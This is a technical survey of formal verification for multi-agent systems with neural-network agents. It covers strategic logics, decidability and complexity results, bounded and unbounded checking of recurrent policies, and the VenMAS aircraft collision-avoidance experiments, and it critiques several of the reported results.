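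A strategy is *uniform* if it chooses the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, illustrates this with a voter who picks candidate 1 or 2 and then either shows a coercer proof of the vote or refuses. With a uniform strategy, the coercer can punish everyone who votes for candidate 2 by punishing anyone who doesn't show him a vote for candidate 1. But he cannot punish *only* those who vote for candidate 2, because all the voters who refuse to show proof look the same to him. A check that assumed full information would report that he can, which is the kind of ability Kurpiewski describes as relying on lucky guesses.

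Every deterministic network computes a uniform strategy, because its output depends only on its observations and memory. If an analysis that assumes full information shows that no strategy works, then no uniform strategy works either. But if it finds a strategy that works, that strategy may depend on something the network cannot observe.

We must also choose what counts as an ability. Suppose car A is in the fog and B is already across. Going would be safe, so in one sense A can guarantee to get across. But A cannot distinguish this state from the one in which both are waiting, where going might cause a crash. On the stricter, *subjective* reading, the same strategy must work from every state the agents consider possible. Kurpiewski adopts this reading because it captures knowing how to play. A bridge player, for example, needs a plan that works for all the hands the opponents might hold.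 The stricter reading also seems right for learned agents, unless they will find out from an outside source which state they are in.

The backwards algorithm also fails when agents have limited sight. If the two cars in the fog have no memory, the algorithm would find that B should go once A is across. One step earlier, it would find that A should go and B should wait. Each step is correct, but together they require B to act differently in two states that look the same to it. The only general remedy is to search over whole strategies. For agents without memory, this makes checking ATL complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it had a fast subroutine for NP-complete problems.

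When agents see only part of the game's state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can correctly answer every question about what a coalition of them can achieve. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by translating a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game. A correct answer about the coalition in that game would show whether the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for all machines.

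The results for finite models are:

| Logic | Sight | Memory | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Full | With or without | Linear in model and formula |
| ATL | Limited | None | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ATL | Limited | Perfect | Undecidable |
| ATL∗ | Full | Perfect | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | Full | Perfect | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | Full | Perfect | Non-elementary |

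Limited sight with memory is also common among learned agents, such as a recurrent network that receives camera images. *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) remarks that limited information suits most applications better, but that researchers consider it less often because it is much harder to verify.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem becomes decidable when observation is *hierarchical*, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. This holds for a car with a camera and a car that receives only part of the camera's data, but not for two cars that each see only their own road. Fixing the horizon also helps, because a finite model then has only finitely many histories and one could in principle try every strategy.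 Methods for neural agents rely on a bounded version of ATL∗. Kurpiewski keeps the infinite horizon and computes two approximations for agents without memory. One is true only if the coalition has a uniform strategy, and the other is false only if it doesn't. The answer is certain when the two agree and remains unknown when they disagree. The tool built on these methods has handled some models with millions of states.

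### How large a model can a tool check?

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli (2026), in *ATL∗AS*, present what they describe as the first available implementation of full ATL∗ on infinite paths. It also has a separate mode for runs that end after finitely many steps. All agents see the whole state. To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ on infinite paths, the tool

1. evaluates any coalition formulas inside φ and replaces them with labels on the states
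2. translates φ into an automaton that follows a path and records progress towards satisfying φ
3. combines the automaton with the game, so that each position includes the current state and the progress so far
4. splits each step into two turns, in which C commits itself to a joint action and the other players then respond
5. solves the resulting *parity game*, in which every position has a number and C wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

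Step 4 implements the order of the quantifiers. The other players move second because C's choice has to work against all of their actions.

The tool stores sets of states as compact decision diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. On a benchmark with a shared counter and runs of finite length, a version that listed the states took more than 27 hours to handle nearly 500,000 of them, while the version with decision diagrams handled over 3 million in less than an hour and a half.

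Longer formulas were a more serious obstacle. On a model with only about 1,000 states, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli asked whether two agents could make the counter reach 1, later 2, later 3, and so on. The time grew roughly linearly up to 11 such goals and exponentially from 12. From 19 goals on, every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources. The difficulty of handling ATL∗ formulas therefore limits the tool in practice, before it begins to solve the game.

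Infinite paths are even harder. They compared their tool on these with a version of the model checker MCMAS that handles one-goal Strategy Logic. The test was to check whether each of several processes competing for a resource can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL∗AS | MCMAS (one-goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

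The new tool is about 2,800 times faster on the largest instance, but that instance has only 257 states. I would not infer from the 3 million states in the finite case that the tool could verify long-running behaviour at a similar scale.

Their most realistic test has an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. For runs of finite length, the tool checked models with over a million states in under an hour. It also computed the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that the attack had not succeeded after ten steps. This budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to judge how suspicious a server looked.

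Real defenders cannot see everything the attacker does. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli approximate this by restricting which actions the defenders may take at each level of suspicion. The defenders' strategies can still use the full state, including the attacker's position, to choose among the permitted actions. The budgets are therefore best read as lower limits, since even defenders who saw everything would fail with less, and real ones might need more.

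None of these models contains a neural network. A car with a real-valued position has infinitely many states, so someone has to reduce it to a finite model and justify the reduction before using a tool of this kind.

### Are worst-case opponents too strict?

A natural complaint is that few drivers would crash just to stop someone else from crossing. If a requirement fails only because of such a driver, we may learn little about real traffic from the failure.

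I think this is a good objection to particular models, but not to the use of games. Whoever writes the model chooses the opponent's available actions and can leave out impossible ones. If B is a car from the same fleet, it can be modeled as part of the coalition or as running its actual policy. The worst case is appropriate when B might be an attacker or its software might change after the check, because a guarantee against all opponents still holds after every update to B, while a test against last year's version may not.

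Between full hostility and full cooperation, we can write down what we assume about B. Suppose we require A to get across only if B does:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(◇(q ≥ 1) → ◇(p ≥ 1)).

This is true, but for a bad reason. A can go immediately. If B waits, A gets across, and if B goes too, they crash, so B never gets across and the requirement asks nothing of A. A strategy can satisfy an "if" by making it false. Adding the safety requirement separately prevents this:

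⟨⟨A⟩⟩(□(c ≤ 0) ∧ (◇(q ≥ 1) → ◇(p ≥ 1))).

Policy W satisfies this formula. For many systems, it seems sensible to require safety whatever the other agents do, and progress only when they do their part. This isn't always possible, because even safety may need an assumption about the other agents, as it did for the cars with cruise control.

Alur and colleagues exclude unreasonable behaviour in another way, using *fairness constraints*. These rule out certain infinite paths, such as those on which B could always go but never does. If B can't wait at the line forever, A can guarantee that it gets across after all, by running W. Checking ATL still takes polynomial time with the simpler kind of constraint, and polynomial memory with the stronger kind.

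The assumption must still hold for the car that A actually meets. It is false if B's designers reason the same way and also choose W.

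## How is a system checked when every agent's policy is fixed?

When every policy is fixed, only the environment can still vary, and verification means checking every path. Hosseini and colleagues do this for a system of several networks with memory, which they call a *memoryful neural multi-agent system*. Earlier methods of this kind covered either a single agent with memory or several agents without it.

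### The model with memory

At step t, agent *i* has a hidden state hᵢ(t), and its network rᵢ computes the action and the next hidden state together:

(aᵢ(t), hᵢ(t+1)) = rᵢ(oᵢ(x(t)), hᵢ(t)).

As before, the environment then moves to some x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a₁(t), …, aₛ(t)).

Let h be the hidden states of all the agents. What can happen next depends only on the pair (x, h), called the *full state*. For a set P of full states, let e(P) be the set of full states reachable from P in one step. Given a set P₀ of starting states and a formula φ of linear temporal logic, the verification problem is to decide whether every path that begins in P₀ satisfies φ.

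The formula φ mentions only x, but the proof must also track h, because a car that has waited nine steps may act differently from one that has just arrived.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

With a fixed horizon, the problem is decidable, which means that some algorithm always answers it correctly. A formula with a horizon is a finite combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of statements that a linear inequality holds after *i* steps. To check whether w·x ≤ d holds after *i* steps, Hosseini and colleagues build a mixed-integer linear program recursively:

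1. Create variables for x(0) and h(0), and constrain them to the starting set.
2. For each later step, add variables for the new full state and constraints that link it to the previous one through the networks and the environment.
3. Have the solver find the largest possible value of w·x(i), and compare it with d.

The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can grow exponentially because each step adds more ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative.

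The solver has to check a formula containing "or" as a whole. Suppose each of two cars, A and B, goes when its light is green, and the environment turns exactly one light green. Then "A is across after one step, or B is" holds on every path, although neither half holds on every path by itself. Hosseini and colleagues derive the decidability of a combined formula from that of its parts. The example shows that separate answers about the parts are not enough to decide the combination, but their theorem still holds because one program can encode the whole formula.

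The recursive encoding replaced a larger one. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, turned a recurrent network into a feed-forward network for a fixed number of steps. In one version, each layer updates the memory with one observation and passes the remaining observations along unchanged. With ten observations of five numbers each, 225 neurons only pass numbers along, and their number grows with the square of the number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed this overhead by linking each hidden state directly to the previous one. Their method covered a single agent, and the 2025 version extends it to several.

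### How bounds loosen over time

Before they use the exact encoding, Hosseini and colleagues try *bound propagation through time*, a method that takes less computation. It tracks the lowest and highest value of every number in the full state as the state passes through the networks and the environment, one step at a time. The resulting box contains every full state the system can reach but may also contain states it can't, so the method can prove an inequality but not refute it.

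Their example is a network whose memory is a single number z, which starts at 0. At each step it receives two new inputs u and v, both between 0 and 1, and computes

y₁ = ReLU(v − u), y₂ = ReLU(u + v), z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)).

Suppose car B runs this network and goes once z is above 2. At every step, y₁ is between 0 and 1 and y₂ is between 0 and 2.

- At step 1, y₁ − y₂ + 0 is between −2 and 1, so z is between 0 and 1.
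- At step 2, y₁ − y₂ + z(1) is between −2 and 2, so z is between 0 and 2. This proves that B is still waiting.
- At step 3, the upper bound is 3, and the method can no longer tell whether B goes.

In fact z never leaves 0, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. It is −2u if v is at least u, and −(u + v) otherwise. As with car B's distance network, the interval calculation treats the two neurons as independent. It repeats this error at every step, and the memory adds the errors up, so the upper bound after *t* steps is *t*.

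Loose bounds can still help the exact method by eliminating some binary variables in advance, which Hosseini and colleagues call *adaptive splitting*. Here u + v is never negative, so y₂ equals u + v and needs no binary variable. Over three steps, this cuts the binary variables from nine to six and their possible combinations of values from 512 to 64. The solver can then show that z is 0 at all three steps.

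### Why no algorithm covers every infinite path

Without a horizon, the problem is undecidable. The proof by Hosseini and colleagues needs only one agent and an environment that stores the agent's last action and shows it to the agent. A recurrent network can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that could always determine whether one of the network's outputs ever exceeds some threshold could also determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. The proof takes its key step from *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), which proves that finding a recurrent network's highest-weighted string is undecidable. If the string's length has a polynomial limit, that problem becomes solvable but is still NP-complete.

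It may seem strange that a network with a fixed number of neurons can hold a program's unlimited memory. The trick is to store the memory in the digits of a number. In the standard construction, a number s between 0 and 1 holds a stack of bits in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The network can then

- read the top bit, which is ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3)
- put a bit b on top, by changing s to (s + 2b + 1)/4
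- remove the top bit b, by changing s to 4s − 2b − 1.

Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, because one can hold the part of the tape to the left of the head and the other can hold the part to the right.

Because the digits are 1 and 3, s is never between 1/2 and 3/4. This gap is needed because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from 0 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier undecidability proof, for agents without memory, built a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible. The problem is still undecidable for these agents, because an agent can put the information it needs to remember in its action, and the environment can store it and return it with the next observation.

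All of this assumes numbers with unlimited precision. A real network has finitely many possible memory states, so the problem is decidable in principle. This is little help in practice, because even sixteen 32-bit hidden values allow 2⁵¹² combinations.

### Unrolling, loops and invariants

The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case, but an algorithm can find a proof or a counterexample for many individual systems. Hosseini and colleagues use three procedures.

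*Unrolling* checks the first k steps of every path. It can refute □φ by finding a violation within those steps, and it can prove ◇φ by showing that every path reaches φ within them. It can't prove □φ or refute ◇φ, because both depend on what happens after step k.

*Loop search* looks for a path that returns to an earlier full state. The system can then repeat this loop forever, which refutes ◇φ if φ fails at every step of the path. Two memoryless cars that both run policy W are in the same full state at steps 0 and 1, so they may wait forever. The memories have to match as well as the positions. If each car counts its steps and goes after ten, its memory keeps changing during the wait even though the positions repeat.

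Some systems never make progress and never repeat a full state. Suppose each car's hidden state starts at 0 and follows h(t+1) = ReLU(h(t)/2 + 1), and each car waits as long as h is below 3. The values are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without ever reaching it. The cars therefore wait forever, but a search for a loop finds none because no state repeats.

The pseudocode for loop search has a flaw. Hosseini and colleagues correctly define a loop as one path that visits the same full state twice. But their algorithm compares the sets of full states that the system can reach after different numbers of steps without satisfying φ, and reports a loop if two sets overlap, even though the overlap may come from two different paths. For example, suppose a car starts somewhere in the first 10 metres of a road and advances 5 metres per step. After one step it is between 5 and 15 metres, which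 overlaps with the starting range, although the car never returns to any position. The algorithm would conclude that the car might never pass the 50-metre mark, when it always does so within eleven steps. Asking the solver for a single path with equal full states at two different steps would fix this. Anyone who receives a loop as a counterexample can also run it to check whether it repeats.

An *inductive invariant* is a set I of full states such that P₀ ⊆ I and e(I) ⊆ I, so every path starts in I and stays there. If φ holds throughout I, the invariant proves □φ. An invariant can also refute ◇φ, by proving that φ is false at every step. For the cars whose hidden states approach 2, the set "both waiting, and each h between 0 and 2" is an invariant, because the next value, h/2 + 1, is then between 1 and 2. Checking a single step therefore proves that the cars wait forever, which loop search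 could not prove.

The hard part is to find the set. Hosseini and Lomuscio had tried the requirement itself, checking whether every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another such state. This often fails for systems that are safe. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre behind a stationary car has not collided yet, but it will, so an invariant has to exclude that state. The 2025 method searches in two other ways:

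- It starts with P₀ and adds whatever the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. For the system (G, W), it collects "both waiting", "A across" and "both across", and then stops.
- It starts with *all* full states, including ones the system would never reach, and computes where the system could be *t* steps later. If all of those states satisfy φ, only the first few steps still need checking. This suits a controller that recovers from any disturbance. It can't prove that the cars never collide, because a collision is final, and a system that starts in one stays there.

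Each procedure can prove or refute only some kinds of formula, and may also return "unknown":

| Procedure | □φ | ◇φ | ψ U φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Refute | Prove | Prove or refute |
| Loop search | Neither | Refute | Refute |
| Invariant | Prove | Refute | Refute |

If a requirement joins two formulas with "and", each formula can be checked with a different procedure. For (G, W), an invariant proves □(c ≤ 0), and unrolling two steps proves ◇(p + q ≥ 2). Bounds from interval arithmetic are enough for an invariant proof, but a refutation needs the exact encoding, because a violation or loop found within loose bounds might not occur in the actual system.

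### What the experiments covered

Hosseini and colleagues trained recurrent policies for three single-agent tasks from the Gymnasium library and one multi-agent task from PettingZoo. In the table, "2 × 16" means two recurrent layers with 16 neurons each.

| Task | Agents | Neurons per agent | Requirement | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1 | 16, 32 or 2 × 16 | Pole always upright, cart near the centre | No horizon, search up to 9 |
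| Pendulum | 1 | 10, 20 or 2 × 10 | Eventually almost upright | No horizon, search up to 20 |
| Lunar Lander | 1 | 2 × 32 | Small tilt after *t* steps | *t* up to 10 |
| Simple Spread | 2 or 4 | 2 × 8 | Agent 1 stays at a landmark, or keeps returning to one | *t* up to 9 |

Each check had a limit of 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the verdicts apply to the approximated tasks.

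On Cart Pole, the tool found an invariant for the 2 × 16 policy at all four angle limits, from π/40 to π/10, in 5 to 12 seconds. It refuted the requirement for the 16-neuron policy at all four limits in under 3 seconds. For the 32-neuron policy, it found an invariant at π/40 in 41 seconds, ran out of time at π/30 and π/10, and spent 7,571 seconds at π/20 without finding one. These results are strange because a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within every looser limit, so the first invariant should have proved all four.

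Pendulum took longer to check, and bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. The checks took 32 to 183 seconds for 10 neurons and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for 20. With two layers of 10 neurons, three of the four checks timed out.

Lunar Lander provides the comparison with earlier tools. The environment is nondeterministic because of wind. With a tilt limit of π/30, the times in seconds were:

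| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | Timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | Timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Up to step 3, bound propagation settled this case without the exact encoding. After that, the speedup from Hosseini and colleagues' new method is smaller. At ten steps, their method is about 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the 2023 method, depending on the tilt limit, although they claim an improvement of an order of magnitude. The larger speedup at long horizons came in 2023, when the recursive encoding replaced unrolling into a feed-forward network.

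Simple Spread is the only task with several agents. The agents should cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and they may start anywhere in a square. Hosseini and colleagues checked two bounded requirements: that agent 1 reaches a landmark and stays there, and that it keeps coming back to one. Checking time grew almost exponentially with *t*. At *t* = 9, the formulas cover up to 18 steps, which for four agents involves 1,152 recurrent ReLUs.

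According to the printed formulas, agent 1 always stays at a landmark but doesn't always keep coming back to one. That is impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the requirement to keep coming back. The two labels were probably swapped. More importantly, both requirements concern only agent 1's position. The other agents' networks affect the result because agent 1 sees where they are, but nobody checked whether the agents avoid each other or cover all the landmarks. The experiment shows that the method can run on four networks at once, but it did not test the kind of joint requirement that the crossing needs.

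### What is lost without probabilities

τ contains no probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how often the wind blows, and a proof covers every pattern of gusts the model allows.

The disadvantage is that a system fails the check if even one path is bad. A lander that tips over in every second landing fails, and so does one that tips over once in a billion. The modeller could leave the rarest gusts out of τ, but then the proof assumes that they never happen.

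Leaving probabilities out of the model affects progress requirements most. Suppose that a car's wheels slip on ice one time in ten when it tries to move off, independently each time. The car eventually gets moving with probability 1, but a model without probabilities includes a path on which the wheels slip forever, so the requirement that the car eventually crosses fails. The same problem arises with policies that choose at random. If two cars each go with probability 0.1, the result is "violated", just as it is for two cars that always crash.

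Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of methods for verifying policies with memory. Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how often a policy misbehaves, and interval bounds include combinations of hidden values that no real history could produce. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, runs the policy to collect hidden states that occur and trains a classifier to recognise them. It then samples hidden states that the classifier accepts and estimates what share of them leads to an unwanted action, to within a chosen error and at a chosen confidence level. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem such as 3SAT.

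The estimate does not replace a proof about paths. It covers one decision at one observation, and it measures a share of the possible memories, which equals the probability of failure only if all those memories are equally likely. For a team, Marzari and Marchesini report the worst agent's score, so the estimate misses the same joint failures as any other method that checks each agent separately.

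## How is it checked that some agents can succeed whatever the others do?

In the aircraft model of Akintunde and colleagues, the pilots choose how hard to accelerate, so we can ask whether one pilot can keep the aircraft apart whatever the other does. Their 2020 method was the first for checking what a coalition of agents can guarantee in a system that contains neural networks.

### Neural interpreted systems

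An *interpreted system* is an older model in which each agent acts only on its own local state. In the *neural interpreted systems* of Akintunde and colleagues, the local state is the agent's private state together with its percept. Each agent also has a *protocol*, which lists the actions it may take in each local state, and a rule for updating the private state after each joint action. The protocol always allows at least one action and never more than finitely many. At each step:

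1. Every agent picks an action that its protocol allows, and so does the environment.
2. The joint action determines the new private states and the new state of the environment.
3. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the environment and the agent's local state.

All these functions must be piecewise-linear.

In the first section, car B went whenever its distance network's output y was above 4. As a neural interpreted system, B could instead have a protocol that allows Go or Wait when y is above 4, and only Wait otherwise. The network then determines which actions are available, and a strategy chooses among them.

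The weights are fixed, so "B can get across" means that B can do so using only the choices this network leaves open, not that more training could produce a network that gets B across.

### Bounded ATL∗

The logic has a horizon, because the problem is undecidable without one. Its formulas combine statements about the state using "and", "or" and two operators:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○ᵏφ means that the coalition C can bring about φ at step k.
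- ⟦C⟧○ᵏφ means that C cannot prevent φ at step k. Whatever C does, the other players have replies that lead to φ.

The second operator makes a general "not" unnecessary, since "C cannot bring about φ" means the same as "C cannot prevent the opposite of φ".

Akintunde and colleagues paraphrase ⟦C⟧○ᵏφ as saying that φ will hold irrespective of what C does, but their formal definition is weaker. At the start of the crossing, ⟦A⟧○(p + q ≥ 1) is true because B can reply to A's Go with Wait and to A's Wait with Go, so that one car gets across either way. But if both cars wait, neither gets across. B cannot guarantee a crossing either, because the cars choose their moves simultaneously.

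Despite the logic's name, "next" always comes directly after the coalition, as in plain ATL. Longer requirements need nesting. For example, A can stay safe for three steps if

⟨⟨A⟩⟩○(safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○(safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ safe)).

The shorter formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○³ safe requires safety only at the third step. It is equivalent to the longer formula at the crossing, where a collision is permanent, but the two can differ for two aircraft, because the model lets the aircraft pass through the same altitude and separate again.

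### One step as a set of constraints

Let x be the current state and next(x, a, b) the state that follows if A does a and B does b, including the new percepts. Mixed-integer constraints can describe "next" exactly, networks included. To express ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ, we need a choice for A that works against both of B's actions:

- δ₁ + δ₂ = 1, where each δ is 0 or 1.
- If δ₁ = 1, then y₁ = next(x, Go, Go) and y₂ = next(x, Go, Wait).
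- If δ₂ = 1, then y₁ = next(x, Wait, Go) and y₂ = next(x, Wait, Wait).
- φ holds in y₁ and in y₂.

The binary variables express the "or" in A's choice to go or wait. The two next states express the "and", because φ must hold whichever action B takes. If φ is "no collision" and both cars are at the line, the solver can set δ₂ = 1, which means A waits. If φ is "A is across", neither value of δ₂ works.

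This program finds *some* state from which A can succeed, but a proof has to cover every starting state. The algorithm therefore searches for a counterexample, a starting state that satisfies ⟦A⟧○(not φ). Now A's two actions lead to two next states, and the binary variables choose B's reply to each:

- y₁ = next(x, Go, Go) if δ₁ = 1, and next(x, Go, Wait) if δ₁ = 0.
- y₂ = next(x, Wait, Go) if δ₂ = 1, and next(x, Wait, Wait) if δ₂ = 0.
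- φ fails in y₁ and in y₂.

Suppose φ is "A is across". With δ₁ = 1, B answers Go with Go, and y₁ is a collision. A isn't across in y₂ either, so the program has a solution and A cannot guarantee φ. If φ is "no collision", the program has no solution because A cannot crash if it waits, so the requirement holds.

A positive verdict thus comes from a program *without* a solution. It proves that a strategy exists, but it does not produce the strategy.

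### Growth with the horizon

For a longer horizon, the same constraints apply to every next state. When all policies are fixed, a counterexample is a single path, so the program grows in proportion to the number of steps. A counterexample to a coalition formula is a tree that contains a reply to every action the coalition could take. With two agents that have two actions each, the number of new states doubles at every step.

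Akintunde and colleagues give two versions of the encoding. The *monolithic* version builds one program, as above. The *compositional* version builds a separate program for each way of resolving every "or", so that several processors can work in parallel. Their rules give these sizes for checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ᵏφ, if φ fails in only one way:

| Steps | Next states in the single program | Transitions it encodes | Separate programs |
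|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 28 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 62 | 124 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column grows so fast because each separate program fixes one complete plan of replies for B. At three steps, B has two possible replies in each of 14 places, so there are 2¹⁴ plans. The single program contains the same combinations, but a solver can often rule out many of them at once.

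Larger coalitions make the growth faster, because every step multiplies the number of states by the number of joint actions the coalition has.

### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Checking bounded ATL∗ is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof comes from a companion study of a single agent, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021). It uses a version of 3SAT in which some variables may be chosen freely ("there is an X₁") and the formula must be true for both values of the others ("for all X₂"). Each step of the system sets one variable to 0 or 1, and the specification requires either that at least one of these values leads to success or that both do. After the last step, the network counts the true clauses.

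The upper bound is coNEXPTIME. If the requirement fails, an algorithm given the right values for the binary variables can confirm the failure in exponential time. It may need that long because the program can be exponentially large.

Akintunde and colleagues leave the gap between these bounds open. It would close if every system that violates its specification had a violating starting state with only polynomially many digits. An algorithm could then guess that state and explore the tree one branch at a time, reusing its memory, and the problem would be PSPACE-complete.

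A standard fact about linear inequalities suggests that such a state always exists. Once we fix which ReLUs are active on every branch, each later state is a linear function of the starting state, with coefficients of polynomial length, provided we count the formula's steps as part of its length. The starting state must then satisfy a list of linear inequalities in its few coordinates. The list may be exponentially long, but if it has a solution, it has one determined by no more of the inequalities than there are coordinates, so the number of digits in that solution doesn't depend on the length of the list.

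### Two aircraft

The tool that implements the method is VenMAS, which passes its programs to the commercial solver Gurobi. Akintunde and colleagues tested it on two aircraft that both use VerticalCAS, a prototype collision-avoidance system. The state consists of

- the altitude h of the second aircraft, the "intruder", relative to the first, the "ownship"
- the climb rates of both aircraft
- the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally
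- the last advisory that each pilot received.

Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units and scores the nine possible advisories, and the one with the highest score becomes the new advisory. If the climb rate already complies with the new advisory, the pilot keeps that rate. Otherwise the pilot picks one of two accelerations.

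Both aircraft use the same nine networks, with the inputs mirrored for the intruder. If they were at the same altitude with the same climb rate and previous advisory, they would receive the same new advisory, like the two cars with a shared policy, so only the pilots' choice of acceleration could separate them.

In the test, the ownship descends at 5 feet per second and the intruder climbs at the same rate. Their horizontal paths converge in 25 seconds. The starting value of h is within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90. The aircraft are "safe" when they are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The two formulas are ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩○ᵏ safe and the weaker ⟦intruder⟧○ᵏ safe, which means only that the intruder cannot prevent safety.

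The times below are in seconds for the first formula. The single program's time is before the slash, and the time for the separate programs, run in parallel, is after it. The time limit was one hour.

| Steps | h = −30 | h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 1.67 | 4.17 / 4.07 | 0.16 / 13.6 | 0.16 / 13.9 |
| 3 | 303 / 104 | 994 / timeout | 0.67 / timeout | 0.85 / timeout |
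| 4 | timeout / timeout | timeout / timeout | 3.20 / timeout | 3.40 / timeout |
| 5 | timeout / timeout | timeout / timeout | 9.63 / timeout | 9.22 / timeout |

At four steps there are a billion separate programs, and this version timed out from every altitude. The second formula needs only 128 programs at three steps, compared with 16,384 for the first, and this version finished from all four altitudes. At four steps the second formula needs 32,768 programs, and this version timed out again.

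The single program did well at 50 and 90 feet, where the aircraft start furthest apart and are already moving away from each other. Even if the choice among the nine networks is already fixed at each point, the five-step program as written contains 124 transitions with 630 ReLUs each, or about 78,000 ReLUs. The tool could hardly have finished in ten seconds unless tight bounds had already determined whether most of these ReLUs were active or inactive. The starting states help keep the bounds tight, since only h varies, and only by 4 feet.

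We learn little about the networks from some of the short checks. The first new percept arrives after the first step, so a one-step check doesn't depend on the networks. The largest acceleration in the model is 11.7 feet per second squared, so in two steps the pilots together can change the separation by at most 47 feet. That is too little to reach 100 feet from −30 or 10 feet, whatever the advisories. From these two altitudes, only the three-step check could depend on the networks.

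The test also covers too short a period for a collision to occur, because after five steps the aircraft still have 20 seconds before their horizontal paths converge. Checking the full 25 seconds would need about 134 million transitions in a single program.

The companion study lists advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 feet *per second*, which is faster than sound, so the intended unit is presumably feet per minute. The choice of unit could change a verdict, because a pilot who is already climbing at 5 feet per second and accelerates at 9.33 feet per second squared reaches 1,500 feet per minute within three steps and then stops accelerating, but would not reach 1,500 feet per second within the test.

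### One program or many?

A solution to any one of the separate programs refutes the property, but proving it requires showing that none of them has a solution, so separate programs should be better at finding violations than at proving that none exist. Akintunde and colleagues suggest this explanation for their report that the separate programs were faster from −30 and 10 feet. The table only partly supports the claim that they were faster, because at 10 feet the single program finished three steps of the first formula and the separate programs did not.

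The companion study shows that the quality of the bounds matters at least as much. In one test, an agent walks across a frozen lake with holes and may slip to either side of the direction it chose. Proving that it avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single program and about 10 with the separate programs. The single program must use bounds that cover all the squares the agent might slip to, and these loosen quickly, whereas the agent's square is fixed in each separate program.

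With one VerticalCAS aircraft and a level intruder, the single program was faster for most starting climb rates. In those cases it finished checking ten steps in under three seconds, while the separate programs took about 170 seconds. The tool reached ten steps partly because the requirement was that *every* path be safe, so a counterexample is one path instead of a tree. The networks were also smaller, with five layers of 20 units.

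In one counterexample, the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 22.5 feet per second. The networks advise it to climb at every step, and the pilot obeys with the gentlest acceleration allowed. The advice is sensible but comes too late to prevent a violation, and after three seconds the aircraft are only 97.7 feet apart vertically.

### Strategies the agent cannot carry out

The ownship's pilot knows only the aircraft's climb rate and the latest advisory, but the strategies in this test can use more than that. A strategy takes the agent's local state and returns a *set* of actions, and the agent may pick a different action from that set in each state of the whole system. A strategy that returns every action the protocol allows is therefore at least as good as any other, and the agent can choose from it as if it knew the state of the whole system. In the terms introduced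 earlier, the strategies are not uniform. Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006), in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore interpret formulas about such strategies as describing what an agent may bring about, "maybe by guessing moves".

This is a serious weakness for learned perception, because it can hide a broken sensor. Suppose B's network always reports a distance of 5 metres, so its protocol always allows both Go and Wait. B can then wait if A is in the way and go if A has gone. A check would report that B can do the right thing in both cases, although a driver relying on the sensor cannot tell them apart. The check does account for the fault if B is outside the coalition, because it then considers every action B's protocol allows. A check of an agent's perception should therefore treat that agent as an opponent.

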